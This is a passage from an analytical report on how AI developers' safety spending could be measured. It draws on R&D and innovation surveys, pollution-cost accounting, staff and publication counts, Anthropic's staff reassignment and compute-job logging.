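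The Foundation for Science and Technology's *R&D in UK economic strategy* puts the upward correction for 2020 at £17.1 billion. *Controversy intensifies over UK R&D tax relief* (2022), from the news outlet Science|Business, reports a revised total of £46.9 billion for 2021, £2.9 billion more than in 2020. These figures imply a revised total of £44.0 billion for 2020, of which the old method had missed 39%.

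That is nearly three times Roper's estimate for Britain two decades earlier, but part of the growth may be real. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Spotlight on quality assessment* (2024) traces the problem to a tax change in 2015 that gave small and medium-sized firms more relief, after which more of them took up R&D. The relief may also have encouraged firms to describe ordinary work as research. ONS decided not to base its correction on the tax data, partly because some claims contained errors or were fraudulent.

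For 2022, ONS replaced the old list with a sample drawn mainly from the full business register, and increased the sample from 5,400 to about 38,500 businesses. The new survey has not reversed the upward revision. According to ONS's *Business enterprise research and development, UK* (2025), British businesses performed £55.6 billion of R&D in 2024, and software development was the largest product group. A better sample can therefore close much of the gap left by missing firms, but it helps less when a surveyed firm does not know how much research it did.

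### Safety teams inside large developers

None of these studies examined AI developers or tried to count safety work, so their results apply to safety only by analogy, and the analogy mostly doesn't hold for a safety team inside a large developer.

The size that matters for an R&D survey is the company's, even for a team of 20 people in a company of 5,000. A frontier developer is almost certain to receive the form and has accountants who record its R&D. Kleinknecht found hardly any gap among firms with 500 or more employees. The British uplift factor was only 1.3 for larger software firms, defined as those with 100 or more employees. ONS official Darren Morgan told a UK parliamentary committee that the survey and the tax records agreed well for big companies.

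The developer's R&D total therefore probably already includes the safety team's research, though outsiders cannot see which part it is. Suppose a developer correctly reports $2 billion of R&D, of which $40 million was for alignment research. The Dutch or British correction would wrongly raise the $2 billion and still not reveal the $40 million. A larger sample or a simpler question about R&D would not reveal it either, because the company would have to say what the research was for.

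### Part-time safety work in product teams

The Dutch evidence applies much better to staff who do safety work as part of another job. An engineer who builds a coding assistant may spend a few days a month finding out how users could misuse it. Like the production engineer with the new coating, she has no budget for this work and probably does not record the hours separately.

Large firms also do informal research. In Kleinknecht's survey, 30.3% of firms with 500 or more employees did R&D without having an R&D department. In Italy, 18.4% of innovating manufacturers of that size did R&D only in departments other than R&D. Undercounting is more likely at small firms, but it occurs because nobody records the work separately, which can happen at a company of any size.

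The difference Roper described between Britain and Germany could therefore arise between two AI developers. Suppose one has a dedicated safety team of 150 people. The other has a team of 100, and 1,000 product engineers who each spend 5% of their time on safety, which adds 50 person-years. Both put 150 person-years into safety, but anyone who counted only the teams would conclude that the first developer did 50% more.

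The engineers' safety work may also be missing from the R&D total, depending on how the company records their pay. If it treats their whole job as product development that qualifies as R&D, the total already includes the safety work, recorded as product development. If they work in customer support or operations, the company may record none of their pay as R&D, even when they invent a new way to detect misuse. Only the second case undercounts R&D in Kleinknecht's sense.

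His method suggests a way to measure this work. A survey could ask developers for a rough estimate of how many person-years staff outside the safety teams spent reducing harm from the company's models. Product managers could probably answer that more easily than a question about dollars.

The answers would be less reliable than Kleinknecht's, however. He could print an official definition of R&D on the form, but there is no official definition of safety. Developers would also have a strong reason to exaggerate, because a high figure would please regulators and the public. Dutch firms may have exaggerated too when they saw the minister's letter. Someone would have to check doubtful answers, as the Central Bureau did by telephone. Even having a sample of staff record their hours for a few weeks would show whether the managers' estimates were reasonable.

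### Small developers and independent evaluators

Small AI companies most resemble the firms in the Dutch study. At a 20-person company, the engineer who tests a model for dangerous answers may also maintain the website, and there may be no separate R&D account. The high British uplift factor for small software firms suggests that official statistics could easily have missed such companies, at least before ONS changed its sample.

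Independent evaluators, which test other companies' models, are a less certain match. They are often small, but research may be most of what they do, so they should know roughly what it costs. Whether a survey covers them could depend on their industry code. Under the old British system, a small evaluator would probably have been on the list if it was classed as a provider of research services, but probably not if it was classed under technical testing, since the uplift factor there was 13.6.

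Even a good sample will leave out most small organisations. Statisticians compensate by giving more weight to the answers of similar firms in the sample. This works well for an industry with thousands of firms but badly for a handful of AI evaluators, because the firm that represents them may be an ordinary software company that does no safety research.

Many evaluators are also non-profit organisations, and little can be inferred about them from the Dutch results, which come from manufacturing companies. ONS's *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* (2026) treats private non-profit organisations as a separate sector from business. The British culture department, DCMS, publishes R&D estimates for the industries it oversees but not for civil society organisations, because it cannot identify them in the business data. In the United States, the Annual Business Survey sampled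 only for-profit businesses until the edition now under way, which also includes non-profits. A non-profit evaluator is usually missing from business figures because it is classified elsewhere, not because it was undercounted. But a total for safety research based only on business surveys would still omit it, even if it kept careful accounts.

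## Spending measures wider than research and development

Since the early 1990s, European governments have asked companies how much they spend on innovation in total, including R&D. The United States Census Bureau asked factories what they paid to reduce pollution, including the yearly cost of running the equipment. The designers of both surveys had to solve problems that anyone measuring AI safety spending will also face.

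### What innovation expenditure includes

Innovation expenditure is R&D plus the other costs of bringing in something new. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), a companion to the Frascati Manual, recommends that surveys collect spending on seven kinds of activity:

- R&D;
- engineering, design and other creative work, including tests, trials and preparations for production;
- marketing, such as market research and launch advertising;
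- intellectual property, such as patents and licences;
- employee training;
- software and databases;
- the purchase or lease of equipment and buildings.

All R&D by a business counts automatically. The other six activities count only if the firm does them for the sake of an innovation, so a course on a new logistics system qualifies but a language course does not. The manual lists an eighth activity, innovation management, but recommends that surveys ask firms only whether they do it, not what it costs.

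Few companies keep their accounts under these headings. A firm may know its training budget without knowing how much of it was for innovation. The OECD therefore offers a second method that follows ordinary bookkeeping. The firm reports its R&D spending, then its other innovation spending on staff, purchased services, materials and capital goods. If an employee spends a third of her time on innovation, the firm counts a third of her pay. Managers who cannot estimate the amount spent can report person-months instead.

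The first Oslo Manual appeared in 1992 and guided the first Community Innovation Survey the same year, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring Research and Development Expenditures in the U.S. Economy* (2005). European rules now require countries to collect three amounts: R&D a company does itself, R&D it contracts out, and all other innovation expenditure. Countries can choose to split the third amount into staff, purchases, capital goods and other spending. Ireland's questionnaire, the CSO's *CIS 2024 Form*, has the same three headings.

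Many companies do not answer innovation surveys. The United States ran two pilots, in 1994 and 2003, and about 57% of firms responded each time. In the third European round, preliminary response rates ranged from 22% to 80% across countries.

### Safety work before and after launch

Innovation expenditure would include some safety work that the definition of R&D leaves out. The tenth run of an established test for dangerous capabilities may be too routine to count as R&D. If the model is new, though, the run would normally count as innovation expenditure, which covers engineering, including the testing and evaluation of new products. Copying a competitor's classifier can also count, because the Oslo Manual, unlike the Frascati criteria, includes reverse engineering that serves an innovation.

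However, the wider measure covers spending only up to launch. The OECD classes later updates, repairs and other services to users as "follow-on" activities. It acknowledges that they can be critical to an innovation's success and suggests that surveys ask whether firms do them, but it excludes them from innovation expenditure. The measure would include the cost of building a classifier and preparing it for a new model, but not the cost of running it to screen customers' requests. It would also exclude account monitoring and most incident response.

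The developer in the earlier example had $60 million of safety R&D and $40 million of other safety costs. Its innovation expenditure would therefore exclude almost all of the $40 million. The survey also has no question about whether a cost was for safety, so the $60 million could not be separated from the rest of the company's total.

### The Dutch estimate for 1992

The Netherlands produced one of the first national estimates of innovation spending outside R&D. *Measuring the unmeasurable* (Brouwer and Kleinknecht, 1995) used the Dutch part of the first Community Innovation Survey, which included manufacturing and services. The sample contained 7,784 firms with at least ten employees, and 52% replied. Besides R&D, the survey covered patents and licences, design, trial production, tooling-up (preparing machines for a new product), staff training, market research, and investment in fixed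 assets such as buildings and machinery.

A trial of the questionnaire in five countries suggested that about half of firms could not answer the spending question properly, so the Dutch survey added a question about the answers firms gave.

| How firms described their spending figures | Manufacturing | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 23.8% | 20.0% |
| Rough estimates | 46.6% | 32.1% |
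| Unable to answer | 29.6% | 47.8% |

Statisticians would normally estimate national spending by scaling up the accurate answers. Brouwer and Kleinknecht could not do so, because the firms that guessed or gave no answer tended to be weaker innovators than the firms with accurate figures. Scaling up would have assumed that these firms spent as much as stronger innovators, making the national total much too high.

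Instead, they used information that nearly all firms had supplied elsewhere in the questionnaire. They worked in four steps:

1. They took only the firms that called their figures fairly accurate and had answered the other questions they needed. There were 292 such firms for spending without fixed assets, and 215 for spending with them.
2. They estimated how innovation spending in these firms varied with R&D on products and services, number of employees, and a few other characteristics, such as industry and whether the firm had acquired technical knowledge from outside.
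3. They used the resulting equation to predict the spending of every firm that had guessed or left the question blank. The predictions replaced the rough estimates as well as the gaps.
4. They added the accurate answers to the predictions and raised the sum to a national total.

For spending without fixed assets, the main part of the equation is

log(innovation spending) = −2.31 + 0.57 × log(R&D) + 0.55 × log(employees) + other terms.

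Because the equation uses logarithms, the coefficients describe proportional changes. If two firms were otherwise the same, one with twice the R&D would spend about 48% more on innovation (2 to the power 0.57 is 1.48). A firm with twice the staff and the same R&D would spend about 46% more. The equation accounted for 71% of the variation between the accurate firms, and the version with fixed assets accounted for 62%.

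The table gives the national estimate in billions of guilders. The figures are rounded, so some columns do not add up exactly.

| Spending on new products and services, 1992 | Manufacturing | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | 3.9 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Other costs, without fixed assets | 3.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Investment in fixed assets | 4.6 | 7.9 | 12.5 |
| All innovation expenditure | 11.5 | 12.2 | 23.7 |

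R&D made up only 26% of innovation expenditure, while fixed assets made up 53%. Without fixed assets, R&D's share rises to 56%. In services, where fixed assets took a larger share of spending, R&D was 19% of the total including fixed assets.

A finer breakdown exists only for 322 firms with fairly accurate figures, and it leaves out fixed assets. R&D made up 69% of the spending it covers. Trial production, tooling-up and training together made up 13%, patents and licences 4%, market research 3%, design 2% and other costs 9%. R&D's share is higher than in the national estimate because the firms that could answer accurately were the stronger innovators.

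Brouwer and Kleinknecht's method works only if R&D and other innovation spending are related in the same way in firms that could answer and firms that could not. They saw no reason to expect a systematic difference, but could not check. Their margin of error for the full total, about 2.3 billion guilders either way, covers chance variation but not any error that would arise if this assumption were wrong. The estimate also omits spending on new production processes and on advertising for new products, which marketing staff in earlier trials could not separate from routine advertising. In the journal version of the paper, Brouwer and Kleinknecht (1997) called the national figure tentative.

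Applying the Dutch ratio to an AI developer would be a mistake. Innovation expenditure in the Netherlands was 3.8 times R&D, and at that ratio $60 million of safety research would imply $228 million of safety spending. But the ratio varied widely even among Dutch firms. Fixed assets made up around three-quarters of innovation spending at manufacturers with 10 to 19 employees and a little over a quarter at those with 500 or more. A safety team has no obvious equivalent of factory machinery except chips, which may already be in the R&D figure.

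The Dutch method of filling gaps will not work for frontier developers either, because it needs good figures from hundreds of companies and there are only a handful of these developers. The question about the quality of replies is easier to adopt. It adds only one line to a form, and it revealed that fewer than a quarter of the firms trusted their own numbers.

### How factories counted the cost of pollution control

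The Census Bureau's survey of Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures is a closer precedent, because it counted spending by its purpose. The Bureau ran it in most years from 1973 to 1994, and again for 1999 and 2005. It asked manufacturing plants what they had invested in pollution control and what they paid each year to operate it, including labour, energy, materials and contract services. Innovation expenditure leaves out these operating costs.

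The cost of equipment added at the end of a production line was simple to count. A chimney filter served only to control pollution, so its whole cost counted as pollution control. Cleaner production processes were harder to count, because a new furnace might emit less smoke and also make better steel. For such changes, plants were supposed to report only the extra cost of the cleaner design. If the furnace cost $10 million and a comparable one without the cleaner features cost $8 million, the plant would report $2 million.

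Safety work at AI developers divides in a similar way. A classifier that screens requests for help with biological weapons resembles the chimney filter because it sits outside the model and the developer can count its full cost. Safety training resembles the furnace because it changes the model itself and may make it more useful to customers. If a developer spends $20 million on the final stages of training and would have spent $16 million without any safety aims, the extra cost is $4 million.

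The weakness of this rule is that the $16 million is hard to estimate. The plant could look up the price of an ordinary furnace, at least while manufacturers still sold one. No developer sells a frontier model without safety training, so a developer's staff would have to estimate the cost of a hypothetical cheaper version, and two honest engineers could differ by millions of dollars.

The rule can also make the better approach look like less effort. Once cleaner furnaces are standard, their extra cost falls towards zero, although the plants still pollute less. Similarly, a developer that made its models safe through better training might report less safety spending than a rival that added filters to an unchanged model. Some of that difference would be real, because the rival does pay more, but a reader who used spending to measure care would rank the two companies wrongly.

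### Two proposals for AI developers

Some researchers have proposed ways to count the costs of AI development, though none set out to measure a safety budget. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) deals with laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute. Because a developer can avoid such a law by counting narrowly, the paper proposes counting all the technical costs of developing a model, including data preparation, the training of other models that teach the final one, and runs that the developer later abandons.

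Their example of a narrow count is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported development cost of less than $6 million. That figure did not include the cost of training R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek had used to improve V3.

Casper and colleagues would let a developer leave out activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, provided that they do not also make the model more capable. Their examples are removing images of child sexual abuse from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Without this exemption, a developer near the legal threshold would have a reason to cut its safety tests. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor could check.

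Such reports would come close to a list of safety costs, but with large omissions. Casper and colleagues do not count human labour, operations or hardware purchases as development, so the reports would leave out most of a safety team's budget and the cost of running safeguards. Work that improves both safety and capability would not qualify for the exemption. The examples show how hard it is to separate the two, because training a model to refuse criminal requests often happens together with training it to follow instructions. Since every exemption lowers the total counted under the law, developers would gain by describing ordinary work as safety. Casper and colleagues expect this problem, so they want the justifications to be open to audit.

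Chan and colleagues want to measure how far AI systems are taking over AI research. Four of their fourteen metrics track the staff time, compute or money that goes into research.

| Metric | What it records | Who would track or report it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | Share of working hours spent on each research activity | Companies, perhaps with software from outside organisations |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of AI researchers, by team | Companies; outsiders could estimate it from public sources |
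| Distribution of compute | Compute used at each stage of development and for customers | Companies, and governments in confidence; outsiders could estimate it |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of R&D spending | Companies, and governments in confidence |

To measure researcher time, software would monitor researchers' screens and sort their work into activities such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing the output of an AI system. The company would then report the average and median share of time spent on each activity. This could be more reliable than asking people to remember their week, but employees may object to the surveillance, and the software would miss thinking done away from the computer. It would also need new categories to measure safety work, because debugging an alignment experiment and debugging a faster training method would both be classed as "writing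 and debugging code".

The headcount would be easier to use, because Chan and colleagues ask for separate figures for each team, including trust and safety. Personnel departments already have most of the data. But the count is meant to cover only AI researchers and excludes legal, operational and product staff, so it would leave out lawyers who work on a safety framework and probably some of the people who monitor accounts.

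The compute metric breaks down a company's computing power by use, including the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI systems, and serving customers. Nearly all of these include safety work. Alignment research counts as experiments, safety training falls in the later stages of training, and classifiers run while serving customers. Chan and colleagues think that companies already track compute closely and that the main difficulty is categorizing the jobs. They suggest a program that labels each job when staff submit it to the cluster. Adding a safety label would be a small change to such a program, though someone would have to decide which jobs qualify. Chan and colleagues rate the information as highly sensitive because it would show competitors how a company does research. They suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only industry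 totals.

Capital share is the percentage of R&D spending that goes to compute. A company that spends $600 million on research compute and $400 million on staff and everything else has a capital share of 60%. Capital share does not measure safety spending, but an outsider might use it to estimate how much a safety team spends on compute. If the team's salaries came to $40 million and its spending had the same 60:40 split, its compute would cost $60 million. This estimate would be too high if safety researchers use fewer chips per person than colleagues who train large models, which seems likely for teams that mainly write tests or policies.

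### A safety expenditure account

None of these sources gives a complete account of safety spending, so the account below combines parts of them. No developer or statistical office uses it. Its basic headings follow the OECD's bookkeeping method. Compute has its own line because AI developers spend so much on it, and grants have one because an R&D survey could easily miss them.

- Labour is the pay of everyone who works on safety, including stock-based pay. Staff who do so part-time count for part of their pay.
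- Compute is the cost of chip time for safety research, tests, safety training and safeguards.
- Purchased services are payments to outside testers, contractors, lawyers and people who report flaws.
- Security and equipment covers the protection of model weights, including the pay of security staff, and any equipment that the company buys mainly for safety work.
- Grants are gifts to outside safety researchers for which the company gets no service in return.

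The next table assigns each of the ten safety activities to the line where most of its cost would probably fall. The third column lists other lines where smaller costs may fall.

| Safety activity | Main line | Other lines |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | Labour | Compute |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Labour | Compute, purchased services |
| Red-teaming | Labour | Purchased services, compute |
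| Safety training of released models | Compute | Labour, purchased services |
| Safeguards that run while a model serves users | Compute | Labour |
| Monitoring of users and AI agents | Labour | Compute |
| Security of model weights | Security and equipment | Purchased services |
| Incident response | Labour | Purchased services |
| Policy, governance and reporting | Labour | Purchased services |
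| Outside testing, bug bounties and grants | Purchased services | Grants, compute |

These assignments are judgements, and a company could organise its work differently. A developer that hired contractors for all its red-teaming would record most of the cost under purchased services. The total would be the same as long as each cost was counted only once.

The OECD ranks its categories to prevent double counting, so software written for research, for example, counts only as R&D. The same method works for safety spending. A security engineer's pay goes under security, even though it is also labour, and the chips a safety team uses go under compute, even if the company bought them as equipment.

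Under the Oslo Manual, a firm reports the full price of equipment in the year of purchase and leaves out depreciation. A developer that bought $1 billion of chips and used them for five years would report the full amount in the first year and nothing in the next four. For safety compute, it makes more sense to depart from this rule and charge for the time each job takes, at one hourly rate for rented and owned chips. If safety jobs used 10 million chip-hours in a year at $2 an hour, the developer would report $20 million. It should publish the rate, since a rate of $3 would add $10 million without any extra safety work.

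Each line would also separate R&D from operations, so readers could compare the account with official statistics. The invented figures below continue the example of the developer with $60 million of safety R&D and $40 million of other safety costs.

| Line, in millions of dollars | R&D | Operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Compute | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Purchased services | 5 | 3 | 8 |
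| Security and equipment | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Grants | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Because the two columns are separate, readers can calculate the $60 million as a share of the company's R&D budget and the $100 million as a share of its total costs, which matches each figure to a total with the same scope.

Costs that serve both safety and another purpose need to be listed separately. Under the pollution survey's rule, the $100 million is a minimum because it includes only what the developer would not have spent without its safety aims. If the developer spent another $80 million on training that made the model both safer and more useful, it could list that amount below the total. Readers would then know that spending connected with safety was between $100 million and $180 million, and could decide for themselves how much of the $80 million to count.

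Finally, each entry would include a note on its quality, as in the Dutch survey. Payroll for a dedicated safety team should be fairly accurate. The time that product engineers spend on preventing misuse would be a rough estimate until someone recorded their hours. A developer that had never labelled its computing jobs might have to leave that entry blank, which would be more useful than a confident guess because a regulator would know which records to ask for next.

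A developer that finds a yearly account too difficult could start with one model. The OECD reports that, in trials of survey questions, firms found it easier to give the cost of a single innovation project than of all their innovation work. A developer could add up the cost of tests, red-teaming, safety training and new safeguards for one release, from the first plans to the launch. It would still need a yearly figure for securing model weights, monitoring and long-term research, which serve many models at once.

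## Counting safety staff and safety publications

No frontier developer publishes an account like the one above, so outsiders have counted what they can find in public sources, mainly employees and papers. Staff counts reflect spending more closely than publication counts do, because a company pays every employee, while one paper can cost many times as much as another.

### The Glass.ai count

For her March 2026 column, Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employed on safety. They declined to say, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate the number. According to the column as republished by Mint, Glass.ai identified 373 people who worked full time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees. That is at most about 3.4% of the staff.

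Glass.ai's software searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. Such work included aligning AI tools with human values, securing them, and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. Job titles were of limited help because many people at these companies have general ones, such as "member of technical staff". Glass.ai gave the companies the benefit of the doubt and counted people with such titles if they might work on safety. It also counted safety "fellows" on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties.

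Olson gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119 of the 373. The other three companies had the remaining 254, but the column does not break that number down by company. It also does not give each company's total staff from the same search, so the 3.4% is an average that could conceal large differences between companies.

A narrower definition gives much lower numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff and OpenAI had 15. It counted only teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size partly from their research agendas and publications. Its author acknowledged that the figures for the big companies might be too low. Glass.ai found several times as many safety staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, unless most of the 254 worked at xAI. The companies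 may have hired more people between the two counts, but much of the difference probably comes from the definition, since Glass.ai also included people who worked on security and users' mental health.

### Why the count could be too high or too low

Glass.ai could easily have missed people. Some employees have no public profile, and others may describe their work vaguely because it is confidential. Employees who investigate criminal accounts, for example, have good reason not to publicize their work. The count also leaves out part-time safety work by product engineers.

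But the count could also include people it shouldn't. Bug bounty participants usually work for themselves or another company, so the 373 may include people who are not among the 11,000 employees. Their inclusion would also be hard to reconcile with Olson's description of the 373 as full-time staff. An employee who has moved to a product team may not have updated her profile, and a "member of technical staff" who once wrote a safety paper may now do something else.

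Olson thought the analysis probably missed some relevant staff, and because it leaves out part-time work, an undercount is more likely than an overcount. But even with a large undercount, safety staff would be a small minority. Glass.ai would have missed about two-thirds of them if their true share of all employees were 10%, and nine out of ten if it were a third.

The share also depends on who is counted in the total, because the 11,000 employees include people in sales, legal and human resources. If half of the employees were technical staff, including all 373 safety workers, safety workers would make up 6.8% of technical staff.

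Sales staff probably make up a growing part of the total workforce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed job advertisements and found that sales and related roles had risen from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic within a year, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. These figures count vacancies, not employees, but filling the vacancies will lower a company's safety share even if it takes nobody off safety work. If a developer with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees hires 1,000 salespeople, its safety share falls from 5% to 3.3%. The number of technical staff is therefore a better denominator than the whole workforce for comparisons over time.

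### The companies' replies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own figures. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed to safety across the company. xAI did not answer her emails.

Anthropic gave the most detailed reply. It said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

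These are two separate objections. If safety work is spread across teams, many employees may do some of it alongside other work, and searching job titles would not find them. This is plausible, and Kleinknecht found the same problem in firms without an R&D department.

The second objection is easier to check. People whose day job is safety have managers and job descriptions, so a personnel department could count them team by team, much as Chan and colleagues propose. Anthropic must have had at least a rough idea of the number to say that 119 was materially too low. The company might have good reasons to withhold it, such as preventing rivals from using it to plan their recruitment. But a reader cannot tell from the reply whether the right number was 150 or 600.

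Olson saw the companies' silence as a sign that safety might not be the priority they claim. The silence is weak evidence on its own, because AI companies are secretive about most things, including their training data. It would be stronger evidence if they published headcounts for other teams.

She also argued that small teams show where a company's priorities lie. One person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84 pages of moral guidelines for its model Claude. But she noted that a core team of about a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. She said such projects draw a lot of attention but have few staff. The protein-folding work also shows that a dozen people can achieve a great deal, so a low headcount is better evidence of low spending than of poor results.

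### Anthropic's reassignment of staff

Eight months after the column, Anthropic released some staff numbers itself. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay proposes principles for AI legislation and describes steps the company had already taken, including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next frontier model. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic was using the extra time to move technical employees to safety, security and alignment projects.

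The fullest report of these moves comes from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. In the preceding months, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no date for their return. Most came from three teams:

- pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text;
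- reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks;
- inference, which runs finished models for users.

Anthropic was also in the process of moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

These numbers measure how many people moved, but not how many were already working on safety. The next table shows why that matters. It assumes that "dozens" means 30, for a total of 130 people moved, and that Anthropic had 5,000 employees, an invented figure. The first row starts from Glass.ai's figure of 119, and the other two start from higher numbers that would fit Anthropic's objection.

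| Safety staff before | Safety staff after | Increase | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 249 | 109% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 430 | 43% | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| 600 | 730 | 22% | 12.0% | 14.6% |

The same announcement could mean that Anthropic had more than doubled its safety staff or increased it by about a fifth. The share rises by 2.6 percentage points in every row, because 130 is 2.6% of 5,000. So an outsider who knew the company's total staff could calculate the change in the share, but not the share itself.

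Glass.ai's 119 would be a risky starting number even if it had been accurate in March. Anthropic probably hired more safety staff over the following months, and some left. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, had already resigned in February, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. The announcement counts people who moved into safety work but does not subtract those who left it.

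It is also uncertain how much the reassigned staff's work changed. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, among other projects, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and begun to replace outside suppliers' software with its own. The company was also improving its pre-training data and reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, to make its models better aligned.

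An engineer who moved from running models for customers to securing the clusters clearly has a new job, while a pretraining researcher who now improves training data for the sake of alignment may be doing much the same work as before with a different aim. Each counts as one person moved. The security work is also a joint cost.

Two months earlier, Amodei had made a broader claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks, informing the public about them, and advocating regulation. A substantial fraction could mean 5% or 40%, and the claim covers lobbying and public communication as well as technical work. If Anthropic published how many safety staff it had on a given date, and how it defined them, outsiders could check this claim and interpret the reassignment.

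### Safety's share of published research

Publications are easier to count than staff because companies post them online. In January 2026, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* collected the titles and dates of everything on OpenAI's blog, Anthropic's blog and Google DeepMind's index of publications.

The study had three steps:

1. A language model, Google's Gemini Flash 3, read each title and estimated the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else.
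2. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no. A title with a probability of 55% counted as safety, and one with 45% did not.
3. For each company, the author fitted a curve to these results to estimate how safety's share had changed over time.

The next table shows what the study covered and the trend it found. The last column is a simple calculation of how far reclassifying one item would shift the share in an average year, assuming each collection ran to the end of 2025.

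| Company | Items | Period | Trend in safety's share | Effect of one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016–2025 | Rising | 17 points |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021–2025 | Falling | 6 points |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | From 2023 | Rising slightly | 1 point |

The decline at Anthropic surprised the author, who called it very robust and concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from around 2023. The author suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might rank equally on recent output alone.

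That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. OpenAI published about six posts a year, so its share in any one year depends heavily on how the language model classified two or three titles. A fitted curve smooths out some of this variation, but even the 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. Classifying posts by title can also miss safety work, since a post that announces a new model may contain long sections on safety tests.

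The author acknowledged several other weaknesses. The study gives every item the same weight, although the items differ between companies. Google DeepMind's index lists research papers, including many on applications, while the other two collections are blog posts that the companies chose to feature. OpenAI also seems to have a higher standard for publishing posts than Anthropic does. The author thought Google DeepMind's figure was probably the closest of the three to the true share of researchers' time, and suggested that a better study would use preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

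The study also seems to have missed much of Anthropic's safety research, because the company publishes a lot of it on a separate alignment site. If half of the 86 posts had been about safety, adding 15 posts from that site would raise the share from 50% to 57%. The omission could also affect the trend. If Anthropic put more of its safety posts on the separate site over time, safety's share of the main blog would fall even if the company published as much safety research as before.

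### How publication policy changes the result

The more basic problem is that developers publish only an unrepresentative part of their research. They have a commercial reason to keep secret the methods that make frontier models more powerful. They have less reason to hide safety research, because publishing it can improve their reputation and help other companies avoid accidents. Google DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main language models and can publish it without helping rivals. Those papers lower safety's share of its publications, but they are not evidence of safety's share of the work on its most powerful models.

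A hypothetical company shows how large the effect can be. It runs 100 research projects a year, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities. In the first year it publishes 8 safety projects and 8 capabilities projects, so safety makes up half of its publications but a tenth of its research. In the second year it does the same research with the same allocation of staff and money. It again publishes 8 safety projects, but it publishes 24 capabilities projects to attract customers, so safety's share of its publications falls from 50% to 25%.

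Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. The publication study acknowledges that safety's share of the research might not have changed, and that the teams behind products such as Claude Code, the company's coding tool, might have become more vocal and more interesting to the public. The reverse could be true of OpenAI, since a company that became more secretive about capabilities would seem to be doing more for safety.

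The author considers the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* a much better version of the exercise. The index avoids the problem of counting posts, but its grades provide little information about spending. Any staff figures the Institute sought through its company survey would also depend on what developers were willing to disclose, and three developers have already refused to correct an estimate they called too low.

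### From people and papers to money

A staff count can be used to estimate spending on safety labour, given an assumed average salary. It is little help in estimating other safety spending, such as compute. A team of 100 people who train experimental models could use many times as much compute as a team of 100 who write policies and investigate accounts. Salaries also vary, and senior researchers from a pretraining team may be paid considerably more than the average safety employee.

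Anthropic's reassignment is better evidence of how its safety spending changed than of how much it spends. "Dozens" means at least 24 people, so with the 100 others the company has committed at least 124 person-years of work to safety annually, provided all of them move, stay and work on it full time. Its total payroll does not rise, because it already employed them. Safety spending rises by their pay and the cost of the compute they use in their new jobs, while capability spending falls. If Anthropic later replaces them on their old teams, capability spending will recover and total costs will rise, but the number of people moved to safety will stay the same.

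Publications are of little use for estimating spending, because a paper by two people who studied an existing model counts the same as one that took a large team and months of computing time. Publications can still show that a company works on a particular problem, such as interpretability, and roughly when it began to publish on it.

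## Counting the computing power given to safety

A developer can measure its compute use fairly precisely because every job occupies particular chips for a known time. Little about compute can be learned from counts of staff and papers. Anthropic has published the share of its research compute that went to safety in one week, and in 2023 OpenAI promised to give safety a share of its compute. The two percentages are not directly comparable because they are shares of very different totals.

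### From a job log to a percentage

To calculate the share of its compute that goes to safety, a company has to log its computing jobs, label each one, and choose a total to divide by. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the most detailed plan. Dean and Larsen want outsiders to be able to check whether a developer has moved compute away from making its models more powerful.

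Each entry in their log would give the job's size in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip), along with who ran it, when, and on what type of chip. They sort jobs into four types:

- R&D, such as experiments and training;
- external inference, which means running models for customers;
- internal inference, which means running models for the company's own use, for example as coding agents;
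- monitoring of other jobs.

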